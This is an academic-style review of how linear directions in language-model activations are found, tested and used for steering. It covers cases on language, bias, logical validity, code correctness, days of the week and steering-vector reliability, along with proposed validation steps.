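The best evidence that a readable direction can control behaviour comes from work on output language. Srivastav (*Steering the Language Axis*, 2026) recorded activations from Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B on 20,000 translated sentence pairs. At each layer, Srivastav ran principal component analysis and kept the component that best separated the two languages. Semantic axes are computed by subtracting averages instead, so the result doesn't directly validate them.

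After a push towards Chinese at layer 18, 99.4% of the characters in the Qwen model's replies to English prompts were Chinese, compared with 2.7% after a random push of the same size. Pushing in the opposite direction cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.1%, while a random push reduced it only to 87%.

The pushes from English to Chinese were five times the average distance between the two languages, well outside the normal range. But a smaller push at layer 17, three times the average distance, still produced output with 95% Chinese characters and little repetition. The method also worked between English and Spanish, so it does more than switch between scripts.

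Removing the axis from the early or middle layers of the Qwen model changed nothing for Chinese prompts, but removing it from the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters in the output from 89% to 18%. So although the middle layers respond to the axis, they don't depend on it, probably because other directions or other tokens also carry information about the language.

The result for the last layer is less impressive than it looks. Next-token probabilities are computed directly from that layer, so an axis there may capture little more than how much likelier the next token is to be a Chinese character than an English word.

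### Differences between unrelated prompts

A random direction is an easy control to beat, because it mostly misses the directions along which activations vary most. A stricter control is the difference between the activations of real but unrelated prompts, which follows this variation without representing any particular concept.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) used this control in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* when testing how sensitive a model is to different directions. They pushed activations in the second layer of Gemma-2-9B and measured how large a push it took to change the second-to-last layer's activations by a set amount. Very small pushes had almost no effect.

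They then compared single directions with mixtures of two. Suppose pushes of size *x*₀ and *y*₀ are just large enough when made along each direction alone. A mixture with parts *x* and *y* is just large enough when

$$\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^p+\left(\frac{y}{y_0}\right)^p=1$$

If the model is equally sensitive to the two directions, an even mixture needs the same total push as either direction alone when *p* is 2. When *p* is above 2, the mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times as large, so the model is more sensitive to either direction alone than to the mixture.

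| Directions | Average *p* | Extra push needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between prompts that contrast in one concept | 2.42 | 6.2% |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 0.8% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 0.5% |

The concept directions differed from both controls, and their average *p* was also above 2 in five other models. The gap is small but hard to dismiss, because the concept directions and the stricter control are both averages of at least 30 differences between real activations.

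The result doesn't show that the directions represent the intended concepts. Any consistent difference between the prompts, such as punctuation, might give a high *p*. Of the 33 concept directions, 19 were for natural or programming languages, which differ in obvious ways, so the result might be weaker for subtler concepts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say that an interpretable steering result does not establish that a direction is one of the model's features. In preliminary searches, they found directions with a high *p* that did not otherwise behave like features.

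### Side effects of bias directions

Spillover can do harm when people use a direction to correct a model. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tests four methods for reducing stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession in ten models. Two of the methods remove a bias direction from the activations, either in the second-to-last layer or in the last five layers. The researchers found each direction by principal component analysis of the differences between phrases like "He is" and "She is".

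Removing the direction from one layer reduced the model's preference for the targeted stereotypes in only 35% of runs, and removing it from five layers did so in 42.5%. An intervention that moved the preference up or down at random would reduce it in about half of runs. This may be because the researchers computed each direction in the final layer but removed it from other layers, where the corresponding direction may differ.

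Chand and colleagues also measured the side effects on an overall score, which multiplies coherence by fairness:

$$\text{score}=C\times\frac{\min(S,\,100-S)}{50}$$

*C* is the percentage of examples in which the model ranks a relevant sentence above an unrelated one. *S* is the percentage in which it ranks a stereotype above its opposite, so 50 is ideal. Across all four methods, the score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of cases, and scores for the other biases got significantly worse in 31.5%.

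These percentages don't isolate the effect of bias directions, because the other two methods edited the model's weights or added instructions to the prompt. A lower score can also come from lost coherence instead of increased bias. For example, if *S* improves from 60 to 55 while *C* falls from 90 to 80, the score stays at 72, even though the model is less biased.

Chand and colleagues show that a correction can make other things worse. They attribute this to overlapping representations, which would fit the spillover between antonym axes. But they do not report the angles between their bias directions or compare their results with those from removing random directions, so their study does not show that overlapping directions are the cause.

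### How well reading predicts steering

The AxBench results give a rough estimate of how well detection predicts steering: the rank correlation across the eight methods is only 0.29, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few methods. The five methods that scored above 0.9 at detection include both the best and the worst at steering.

The two sparse autoencoder rows differ only in how the feature was chosen. Choosing it by how well it detects the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

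Reading accuracy is also a poor guide to which layer to steer. In the smaller Gemma model, the difference in means detected concepts about equally well at layers 10 and 20 (0.948 and 0.946), but its steering score dropped from 0.297 to 0.178.

These are averages over many concepts, so they can't show how often a direction that detects a concept well also steers the model well. They do show that high detection accuracy can accompany almost any steering result. The method used to find the direction matters more, and among directions built only for detection, the difference in means is the safest choice.

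## When does the method find the wrong direction, or none?

The method finds the wrong direction when the two poles differ in something besides the intended concept. If the concept does not lie along a single line, there is no correct direction to find. Even a good direction may stop matching the concept as a conversation goes on or after further training. Adding pole words reduces random error but fixes none of these problems.

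### A name does not fix the concept

Two axes with the same name can measure different things, because the calculation uses only the vectors at the poles and not the name. The soft-to-hard axis for journals runs from the social sciences and humanities to mathematics and physics, while an axis between the words "soft" and "hard" probably runs from gentle to harsh. In the survey that Kozlowski and colleagues used, "soft" fell near "lazy", at the opposite end from "sword" and "army". A sociology journal about prisons would be soft in the first sense and fairly hard in the second.

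Concept directions have the same problem, since their names usually come from how someone labelled a dataset. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, followed up reports that a single direction separates reasoning from memorisation. The reasoning prompts were mathematics problems and the memorisation prompts were trivia questions. In a first comparison, a classifier using only prompt length sorted about 96.5% of them correctly. Nabi then assembled 400 prompts with similar lengths in both groups. This cut the length classifier's accuracy to 65%, but a classifier using only vocabulary still reached 96%.

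The difference in means from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, separated two groups of tasks with 99.75% accuracy. "Mathematics versus trivia" describes that direction at least as well as "reasoning versus memorisation". Nabi claims only that it separates the two groups, and avoids the word "memorisation" because a model may also answer a factual question by reasoning.

### A trait that the axis and the ratings share

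Agreement with human ratings doesn't settle what an axis measures either. Suppose that scores on a kind–cruel axis correlate at 0.6 with ratings of kindness, and that the scores and the ratings each correlate at 0.7 with ratings of good–bad. Goodness alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The partial correlation measures what remains between the scores *x* and the ratings *y* when good–bad, *z*, is held fixed:

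$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{1-r_{xz}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{yz}^2}}=\frac{0.6-0.49}{1-0.49}\approx 0.22$$

The axis accounts for 36% of the variation in kindness ratings overall, but for only about 5% of the variation that good–bad leaves unexplained.

Even 0.22 may be too high, because good–bad ratings contain some error, and holding them fixed does not fully hold goodness fixed. If their reliability were 0.8, the two correlations with true goodness would be 0.7/√0.8, or 0.78, and the partial correlation would drop to about −0.03.

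The calculation can also remove too much. Kindness is one way of being good, so part of what the kindness axis shares with good–bad is kindness itself. A low partial correlation therefore shows that the axis measures little beyond goodness, but the axis may still rank words correctly by kindness.

Choosing pole words that match on the shared trait sometimes avoids the problem. "Calm" and "lively" are both pleasant, so they suit an axis for activity. Finding such words is much harder for kind–cruel, because nearly all words for cruelty also describe something bad.

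### Logical validity and plausibility

A shared trait can also mislead when the poles are sets of texts. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the conclusion is false. For example, "All canines are cats" and "All canines are dogs" together imply that some dogs are cats. People tend to accept arguments as valid when they believe the conclusion, and Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found the same tendency in language models. They wrote 1,280 arguments, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, it judged this share correctly:

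| Argument | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid | 68% | 98% |

On average, the model was 35 percentage points more accurate when the truth of the conclusion pointed to the right answer.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then computed two directions as differences in mean activations at the last token before the answer. One was between arguments the model classified as valid and invalid, and the other was between statements it classified as true and false. They compared the two directions in layers where steering flipped more than 75% of the answers. In their two main models, the cosines between them were 0.48 to 0.64. The validity direction's cosines with two control directions, for harmlessness and for whether one term is more general than another, were only −0.17 to 0.13. In some late layers, adding the truth direction also flipped judgements of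 validity, and adding the validity direction flipped judgements of truth.

Part of this overlap comes from how the researchers formed the groups. They used the model's own answers as labels, and the model often called invalid arguments valid because their conclusions were true. If the four kinds of argument in the table were equally common, 68% of the arguments it called valid would have true conclusions, compared with 33% of those it called invalid. The validity direction would then partly reflect plausibility even if the model represented the two concepts separately.

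This can't be the whole explanation. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, their judgements depended much less on plausibility, which made the groups better balanced, but the similarity between the directions did not change significantly. The wording of the answers may also contribute, because the comparison used late layers, which help determine the next token, and "valid" and "true" are similar answers.

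Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate the concepts. They subtracted the average activation on the truth task from the average on the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference while the model judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the advantage of plausible conclusions from 35 points to 7. They picked the layer with the best results, so the effect on new arguments may be smaller. Accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made about as many mistakes as before, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was true.

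### Cleaner pairs for code correctness

If unwanted differences between the poles cause these failures, pairs that differ only in the concept should prevent them. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested this on computer programs in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they looked for a direction that separates correct programs from faulty ones. They tested each direction by using it to pick the correct program from four candidates, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

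They built directions by difference in means and by principal component analysis. Difference in means did better on both collections of programming tasks, but no other choice worked best everywhere. When difference-in-means directions were built and tested with plain prompts, averaging the activations over the whole program scored 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, while using the last token alone scored 48% to 54%. On HumanEval, the last token did better, scoring 65% to 75% against 50% to 64% for the average.

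The programs used to build the direction mattered even more on BigCodeBench. These are averages for the difference in means:

| Programs used to build the direction | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection, correct solution and a failed attempt | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Another collection, MBPP+ | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Tasks written by a language model | 21.5% | 42.6% |
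| Same collection, correct solution and a copy with one fault | 19.6% | 47.6% |

The last row has the cleanest pairs, which Ribeiro and colleagues made by inserting a single fault into the correct solution, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. In the ordinary pairs, a language model wrote the failed attempt independently, so it could also differ from the correct solution in variable names, style and algorithm. The direction from the clean pairs was 83.3% accurate on new BigCodeBench pairs of the same kind, but it did worse than guessing on the four-candidate test.

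A poor choice of layer explains some of the drop. Choosing the layer on BigCodeBench's own candidates raised the result from 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. Using every available pair instead of one per task slightly improved accuracy on new single-fault pairs, to 85.9%, but did not improve it on the candidates.

The difference between a program and a damaged copy of itself is evidently not the same property as the difference between a working program and an independent failure, although both could be called "correctness". Style may also have given the ordinary pairs an unfair advantage. Their correct programs were the collection's own solutions and their faulty ones came from a language model, so the direction could partly reflect that difference in style, which would help again if the four candidates had the same two origins. However, rewriting the single-fault copies with a language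 model, which should restore some of the difference, left the result at 19.0%.

### Misleading wording

Trained probes can rely on incidental cues too. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression probes on four models to predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it asks the system to change something, such as making a booking. On 920 ordinary requests, the probes got all three answers right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. On 220 requests with misleading wording, this fell to between 58.2% and 62.3%.

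One of the misleading requests is for the number of cables listed in a report called "Current Stock". The title suggests that the system must look up live data, but the request already includes the number.

The probes had learned more than vocabulary, because three classifiers that used only the text fell further, from between 83% and 86% to between 36% and 39%. But the advantage was uneven. For Llama 3.1 8B, Choo and colleagues report these results on requests designed to mislead about each question:

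| Question | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 97.3% | 72.7% |
| Needs processing | 97.3% | 67.1% |
| Asks for a change | 99.2% | 97.3% |

Guessing would get half of these right. The third question may have held up because the researchers labelled requests by their explicit verbs, such as "book" or "find", so the wording largely determines the right answer.

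Adding misleading requests to the training set might help, but Choo and colleagues used theirs only for testing. They also did not test differences in means, which probably have the same weakness.

### The gender of a word and the gender of a person

In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) studied sentences that explicitly state a person's gender. They trained a small Dutch BERT model on 26 million words from books. To find a gender direction, they trained a linear support vector machine, another kind of classifier, on the model's activations for words like "king" and "queen". The classifier was more than 92% accurate on words held out from training. They then scored the profession word along this direction in sentences such as "She is a plumber".

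The profession word fell on the side of the subject's gender in 82.5% of sentences that matched the stereotype and 43.7% of sentences that went against it. Dutch has special feminine forms for some professions, and these usually scored as female. For the ordinary forms, which Dutch uses for both men and women, the published accuracies imply the following shares:

| Profession | Scored as male when the subject is a man | Scored as male when the subject is a woman |
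|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 93% | 91% |
| Mostly women | 40% | 40% |

The subject's gender made almost no difference to which side the word fell on. The direction seems to measure the gender usually associated with a word, not the gender of the person in the sentence, though "gender" is a reasonable name for either.

But the result doesn't show that the model ignores the subject. Klein and colleagues counted only the sign of each score, so "she" could have moved "plumber" a long way towards female without moving it past zero. The model also doesn't need to store the subject's gender in the activation for "plumber", since "she" is still in the sentence. A larger model might combine the subject's gender with the profession more thoroughly, but testing that would require comparing scores for the same profession with different subjects.

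### Poles that are not opposites

Subtracting one pole from the other assumes that anything closer to the first is further from the second. Suppose a model represents how funny a story is along one coordinate and how sad it is along another. The funny–sad axis is then (1, −1). A story that is both funny and sad, at (1, 1), and a story that is neither, at (0, 0), both have a dot product of 0 with this axis, so it can't separate them, whichever pole words are chosen.

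Klein and colleagues argue that male and female are not opposite poles in their model. They trained classifiers that each used one coordinate of the activations. Many of these classifiers recognised most male examples, but few recognised most female ones. The researchers conclude that male information is spread across many coordinates, like a default, and female information is concentrated in a few.

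This evidence is weak because the pattern could partly reflect which label the classifiers default to. A classifier trained on a coordinate with no gender information may label almost everything male, and it would then label almost every male example correctly.

When two poles aren't opposites, the remedy is to build a separate direction for each by comparing it with neutral texts, as Sun and colleagues did for emotions. A story can then score high on both directions or on neither.

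### Days of the week

Some concepts need more than one dimension even though nothing is wrong with the examples. Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle, with day *k* at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\;\sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
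| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

When the days of the week lie on a circle, an axis along the first coordinate gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score. Turning the axis doesn't help, because scores on any axis rise along one half of the circle and fall along the other.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. By their definition, a concept needs several dimensions only if no rotation separates it into coordinates that vary independently or into parts that never occur together. A circle qualifies because knowing one coordinate always limits the other. Latitude and longitude do not qualify if they vary independently, because two ordinary axes describe them completely.

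To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them problems like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about as many as it would by guessing, so having the circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

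Engels and colleagues also found that phrases such as "very late" moved a day towards the next one, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this and found otherwise. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved days by similar amounts.

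Steering confirmed that the position between two days did not represent the hour. Moving a day halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the circle, from late to early, changed it by 1.8 hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved activations towards the centre of the circle instead of along the circle between the two days.

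Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. This makes the failure of a single axis less serious than it looks, because the difference in means between Monday and Thursday is still the right vector for changing one into the other, and the time of day still has an ordinary direction. But the days can't all be placed on one scale. Because days are separate categories, the result may not carry over to concepts that vary continuously, like colour.

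It is unclear how many concepts need several dimensions. Engels and colleagues were surprised to find so few that they could interpret. They suggest that their search may have missed others, and note that a circle is still linear in a broader sense, because it lies in a plane.

### Directions that move

Context can move activations while leaving the differences between them mostly unchanged. Gupta and colleagues took nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a day of the week. Activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 times the circle's radius from their average. When they put each of the seven days at the end of the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations, this distance fell to 0.23. The preceding text had mostly moved all seven activations together, so comparisons within one context were much more reliable than comparisons between contexts.

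*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The change affected information related to the conversation, while the representation of general information mostly stayed the same.

This suggests that the statements moved and the direction stayed fixed, because a rotated direction should have misplaced general facts too. If so, rebuilding the direction from general facts would change little. The direction may track what holds within the current conversation, which could differ from what is true during a role play, so "factual" may be the wrong name for it.

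Further training can rotate the direction. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version further trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The difference in means between mathematics and trivia prompts in the original model had an average cosine of only 0.45 with the one in the new version, and 0.17 in the layer where it changed most. The directions from trained probes had almost the same average cosine. But running the same recipe again on the same texts is enough to fix the problem, since the directions Nabi rebuilt in the new version separated the prompts as well as before.

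The old direction may still be of some use. The distance between the two group averages along it is the full distance multiplied by the cosine, so on average a little under half would remain. That could be enough to separate groups that hardly overlapped. Still, training methods that compute a direction once and keep using it assume that the direction stays the same, which Nabi's results contradict.

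### Would better contrast sets help?

Defenders of linear directions reply that many failures come from poor contrast sets and not from the absence of a direction. The answer differs between failures:

| Failure | More words or texts of the same kind | Better-chosen poles | Another approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The axis tracks a shared trait | No | Yes, if the poles can match on the trait | Hold the trait fixed when comparing scores with ratings |
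| Validity overlaps with plausibility | No | Partly, by balancing true and false conclusions in both groups | Subtract the average activations of the two tasks |
| The code direction fails on new programs | No | Only if the pairs resemble the programs to be scored | Choose the layer on similar programs |
| Wording misleads the probe | No | Probably, but untested | None tested |
| The poles are not opposites | No | No | Use one direction per pole |
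| The days form a circle | No | No | Use a plane, or a direction for each pair of days |
| Further training rotates the direction | No | Not needed | Rebuild it from the same texts |

Good evidence supports the reply in some cases. For example, the weight axis that failed on animals probably needed only better pole words. Nabi's rebuilt directions show that a low cosine with an old direction does not mean the information is gone.

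But a defender can also use this reply to excuse any failure, since they can always say that better pairs would have worked. The reply is testable only if someone says in advance which pairs should do better. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, predicted that single-fault pairs would sharpen the correctness direction, and the prediction failed on both collections.

Single-fault pairs were probably the wrong contrast for judging independent attempts. But if each kind of fault needs its own contrast set, the evidence supports several directions for particular comparisons between programs rather than one direction for correctness.

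## How can an axis be tested before it is trusted?

Before steering with an axis, researchers can check whether the pairs used to build it differ in a similar direction and whether its two poles separate along it. Axes that do well on both checks tend to steer more reliably. But an axis can pass both and still measure the wrong concept, so researchers also need human ratings, control axes and measurements of side effects before they can trust that it measures the concept it is named after.

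### Steering that works only on average

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a chatbot's personality, opinions or goals. Each question had one answer that showed the behaviour being tested and one that didn't. They filled in each answer in turn and took the difference between the activations at the answer token. Averaging these differences over a set gives a difference-in-means vector. They added positive and negative multiples of this vector to the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and measured how the log odds of the answer showing the behaviour changed.

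For every behaviour, the effect varied widely from question to question. For several behaviours, steering moved nearly half of the questions the wrong way.

The answer labels explain part of this variation. Tan and colleagues made "A" the answer that showed the behaviour in half of the questions and "B" in the other half, so the difference between the letters cancels in the average and stays out of the axis. Steering still often worked better towards one letter, and which letter depended on the behaviour.

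A badly chosen layer is a less likely explanation, because searching again on the worst behaviours gave the same layer in almost every case. Behaviours that steered well in one model also tended to steer well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A behaviour that fails in both models might have no single direction in either, or its questions might be poor, and Tan and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

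They also tested the axes on changed prompts, for example with an added instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer on the original prompts were mostly easy to steer on the changed ones too, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Changing the prompts is a harder test of the linear representation hypothesis than asking new questions in the old format. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region, so success on similar prompts doesn't show that one direction works everywhere.

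### Agreement between pairs and separation of the poles

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of these failures in the pairs that define each axis. The thesis covers 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. One is a preference for immediate rewards, measured with questions such as whether to take $10 now or $100 after a week. Braun built each axis from 250 pairs at layer 13 and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

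Directional agreement is the average cosine between each pair's difference **Δ**ᵢ and the axis **a**, which is the average of those differences:

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\mathbf{\Delta}_i,\mathbf{a})$$

Separation, written *d*′, compares the two poles' scores along the axis. It divides the gap between their averages by their typical spread:

$$d'=\frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}}$$

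If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a random example from the positive pole outscores one from the negative pole 76% of the time when *d*′ is 1, and 92% of the time when it is 2.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter paper on the same experiments, give these rank correlations across the 36 behaviours:

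| Compared with directional agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Average steering effect | 0.76 |
| Share of questions that moved the wrong way | −0.78 |
| Separation *d*′ | 0.71 |

Average agreement fell steadily from 0.48 for the six most steerable behaviours to 0.19 for the six least steerable. Separation also predicted the size of the effect and the share of questions that moved the wrong way.

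The correlation with the size of the effect is probably inflated, because Braun added each axis at its full length, and an axis is shorter when the pairs it averages disagree more. If all differences have length *L* and their agreement is *A*, the axis has length *LA*, so an agreement of 0.48 gives a push 2.5 times as long as an agreement of 0.19. The measurements in the thesis fit this, since the typical difference was about twice as long as the axis for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The correlation of −0.78 is better evidence, because a longer push should mostly enlarge effects and not reverse them.

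Low agreement does not mean that the axis is unstable. If the differences have equal lengths and an average cosine of *r* with each other, then

$$A^2=\frac{1+(n-1)\,r}{n}$$

Combined with the earlier averaging formula, this gives the following values for 250 pairs:

| Directional agreement | Average cosine between two pairs' differences | Expected cosine between two axes from separate sets of 250 pairs |
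|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even for the least steerable behaviours, a new set of pairs should give nearly the same axis. An axis can therefore be highly reproducible and still shift the model's answers in the wrong direction on nearly half of the questions.

The last row shows the agreement of unrelated differences. It is above zero because each difference is part of the average it is compared with. With ten pairs, this baseline rises to 0.32, so agreement scores from sets of different sizes are not comparable unless researchers compare each difference with the average of the others.

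Measuring separation on the training examples causes a similar problem. Braun also tested directions from trained classifiers, and these separated the two poles completely even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. The classifiers were trained on 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each, and a linear classifier can nearly always separate so few points perfectly, however they are labelled. Measuring separation on new pairs would give a fairer estimate.

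### Later work on prediction

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation correlate with steerability across several families of models, after controlling for major confounders. It also reports that, on artificial data where the true direction was known, the measures closely tracked how well the recovered direction lined up with the true one. That alignment can't be checked in a real model.

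The same measures can help choose a layer. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Predictable Steering* that *d*′ reliably identifies the best layer for steering. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) finds that directional agreement is also a strong guide, and that the best layers depend heavily on the concept. Both measures need only the training pairs, so they take much less computation than steering at every layer.

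Neither measure accounts for what later layers do with the direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes factual concepts that are present at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B but not aligned with the model's output. Steering them at that layer has no effect. A measure of how linearly separable a concept is in the output space predicted steering effects better, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 in three models. The same measure, computed in a small Qwen model, also predicted effects in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a correlation of 0.85.

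*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that steering succeeded much less often for surface features, such as emoji use and punctuation style, than for more abstract concepts. Texts with and without emoji should be very easy to tell apart, so good separation is probably not enough to show that a direction can steer a model.

### One direction or many?

Braun also tested whether better prompts would give better axes. The questions stayed the same, but the seven prompt types used different combinations of a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples.

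Axes built from different prompt types often pointed in very different directions. The average cosine between axes for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 across pairs of prompt types. Yet all seven types had a positive average effect, and none was clearly best, although the largest average effect was about twice the smallest. With each type, the effect went in the wrong direction on 29% to 43% of questions.

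A simple approximation explains how such different axes can all work. Let **g** be the direction in which a small change to an activation raises the log odds fastest. A small push of length α along the unit vector **â** then changes the log odds by about

$$\alpha\,\|\mathbf{g}\|\cos(\mathbf{\hat a},\mathbf{g})$$

Successful steering does little to narrow down the direction, because the push works whenever the axis has a positive cosine with **g**, which is true of half of all possible directions. Even mutually perpendicular axes can all work. Two such axes can each have a cosine of 0.71 with **g**, and seven can each have a cosine of 0.38.

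The direction **g** can also differ from one question to the next, so two axes that perform similarly on average may succeed on different questions. In the thesis, behaviours that steered well with one prompt type generally steered well with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative.

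These results suggest that the method finds one of many usable directions. Researchers need further criteria to call one of them "the" direction of a concept, such as few side effects on other concepts and success across different kinds of prompt. A concept might still have one best direction that all seven axes partly share. Researchers could test this simply by averaging the seven. If the shared part produces the steering effect, the average should steer at least as well as the separate axes after a push of the same length, with fewer side effects.

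Directional agreement predicts which behaviours will steer well when the prompts follow one format, but it is a poor way to choose between formats. Prompts with instructions or worked examples had higher agreement, and for some of these types the axis from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the axis from all the pairs. But their axes were not clearly better for steering. With an instruction, every positive prompt contains the same text and every negative prompt contains its opposite, so all the differences share whatever distinguishes the two instructions. Like any shared error, this raises agreement without improving the axis.

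Braun concludes that unreliable steering depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour and that better training data can't fix it. The evidence for the claim about training data is weak, because all seven types used the same questions, and badly written questions would have harmed all of them. Braun also acknowledges that the correlations in the thesis don't establish a cause.

### Agreement between models

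Another test is to compare an axis across separately trained models. In *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026) compared six vision-language encoders, which place images and text in one vector space. They built each axis from a single pair of adjectives, such as "modern" and "traditional", and scored images of 4,950 objects in ten categories, including chairs, jars and cars. All the objects were plain grey, so only their shape could affect the scores.

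For each axis and category, Bux and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the scores from every pair of encoders. They repeated this with only one adjective per axis instead of a difference:

| Adjectives | Example | Agreement, both poles | Agreement, one pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | tall–short | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Impressions | elegant–messy | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Unrelated to shape | sweet–sour | 0.14 | 0.21 |

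Random directions had an average agreement of almost exactly zero, so they would have been too easy a comparison. Axes between unrelated adjectives reached 0.14, which is a better baseline for deciding whether encoders agree about elegance. The last column also supports subtracting one pole from the other, since the advantage of impressions over unrelated adjectives shrank from 0.23 to 0.06 with only one pole.

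Bux and colleagues conclude that the encoders agree about impressions almost as consistently as about geometry, but their agreement about geometry was poor, at 0.44. Whether one bottle is taller than another for its width is a matter of fact, so encoders that measured it well would agree far more closely. Correcting for noise from the choice of camera angles raises the figure only to 0.55. Using one word per pole probably adds a lot of error.

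Agreement between encoders also varied by object category. For three pairs of adjectives used in every category, it ranged from 0.21 for bookshelves to 0.51 for jars. On the luxurious–cheap axis, it was 0.47 for jars but only 0.10 for bookshelves, which was below the baseline. Encoders agreed more on axes that aligned with the main ways a category's objects differed, with a rank correlation of 0.72 for impressions. As with Grand and colleagues' scales, an axis that works for one category has to be tested again before it is used for another.

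Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. If two models' scores each correlate with human ratings at *v* and their errors are unrelated, the scores correlate with each other at *v*². A correlation of 0.36 between models would then imply a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings. But models trained on similar web pages probably make similar errors, so their scores could correlate at 0.36 even if they were uncorrelated with human ratings. Bux and colleagues did not collect human ratings, and they warn against reading their results as agreement with human judgement.

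### A test procedure for a soft–hard axis

Suppose a researcher wants an axis for how soft or hard people consider the thing that a word names, built from a language model's middle-layer activations. No published study seems to have run all of the following tests on one axis:

| Step | Claim it supports | Result that counts against the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Build the axis from two separate sets of pairs and compare | The axis is reliable | The two axes agree no better than axes from unrelated words |
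| Compare scores of held-out words with ratings | The axis orders words as people do | Word frequency or axes between unrelated adjectives match the ratings as well |
| Hold good–bad fixed | The axis measures hardness and not general evaluation | Almost no correlation remains |
| Compare with differences between unrelated prompts | The results depend on the soft–hard contrast | Many of the control axes do as well |
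| Steer, and measure other scales too | Later layers respond to the axis as a scale of hardness | Many words move the wrong way, or other scales move as much as soft–hard |

A failure counts mainly against the claim in its row. For example, an axis that orders words well but doesn't steer the model is still useful for scoring words. A failure at the first step is more serious, because scores that change with the choice of pole words can't support any of the other claims.

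Before looking at any results, the researcher should write down what "hard" means (here, resistance to pressure) and fix the layer, the prompts and the scoring rule. The researcher also needs to centre the item activations.

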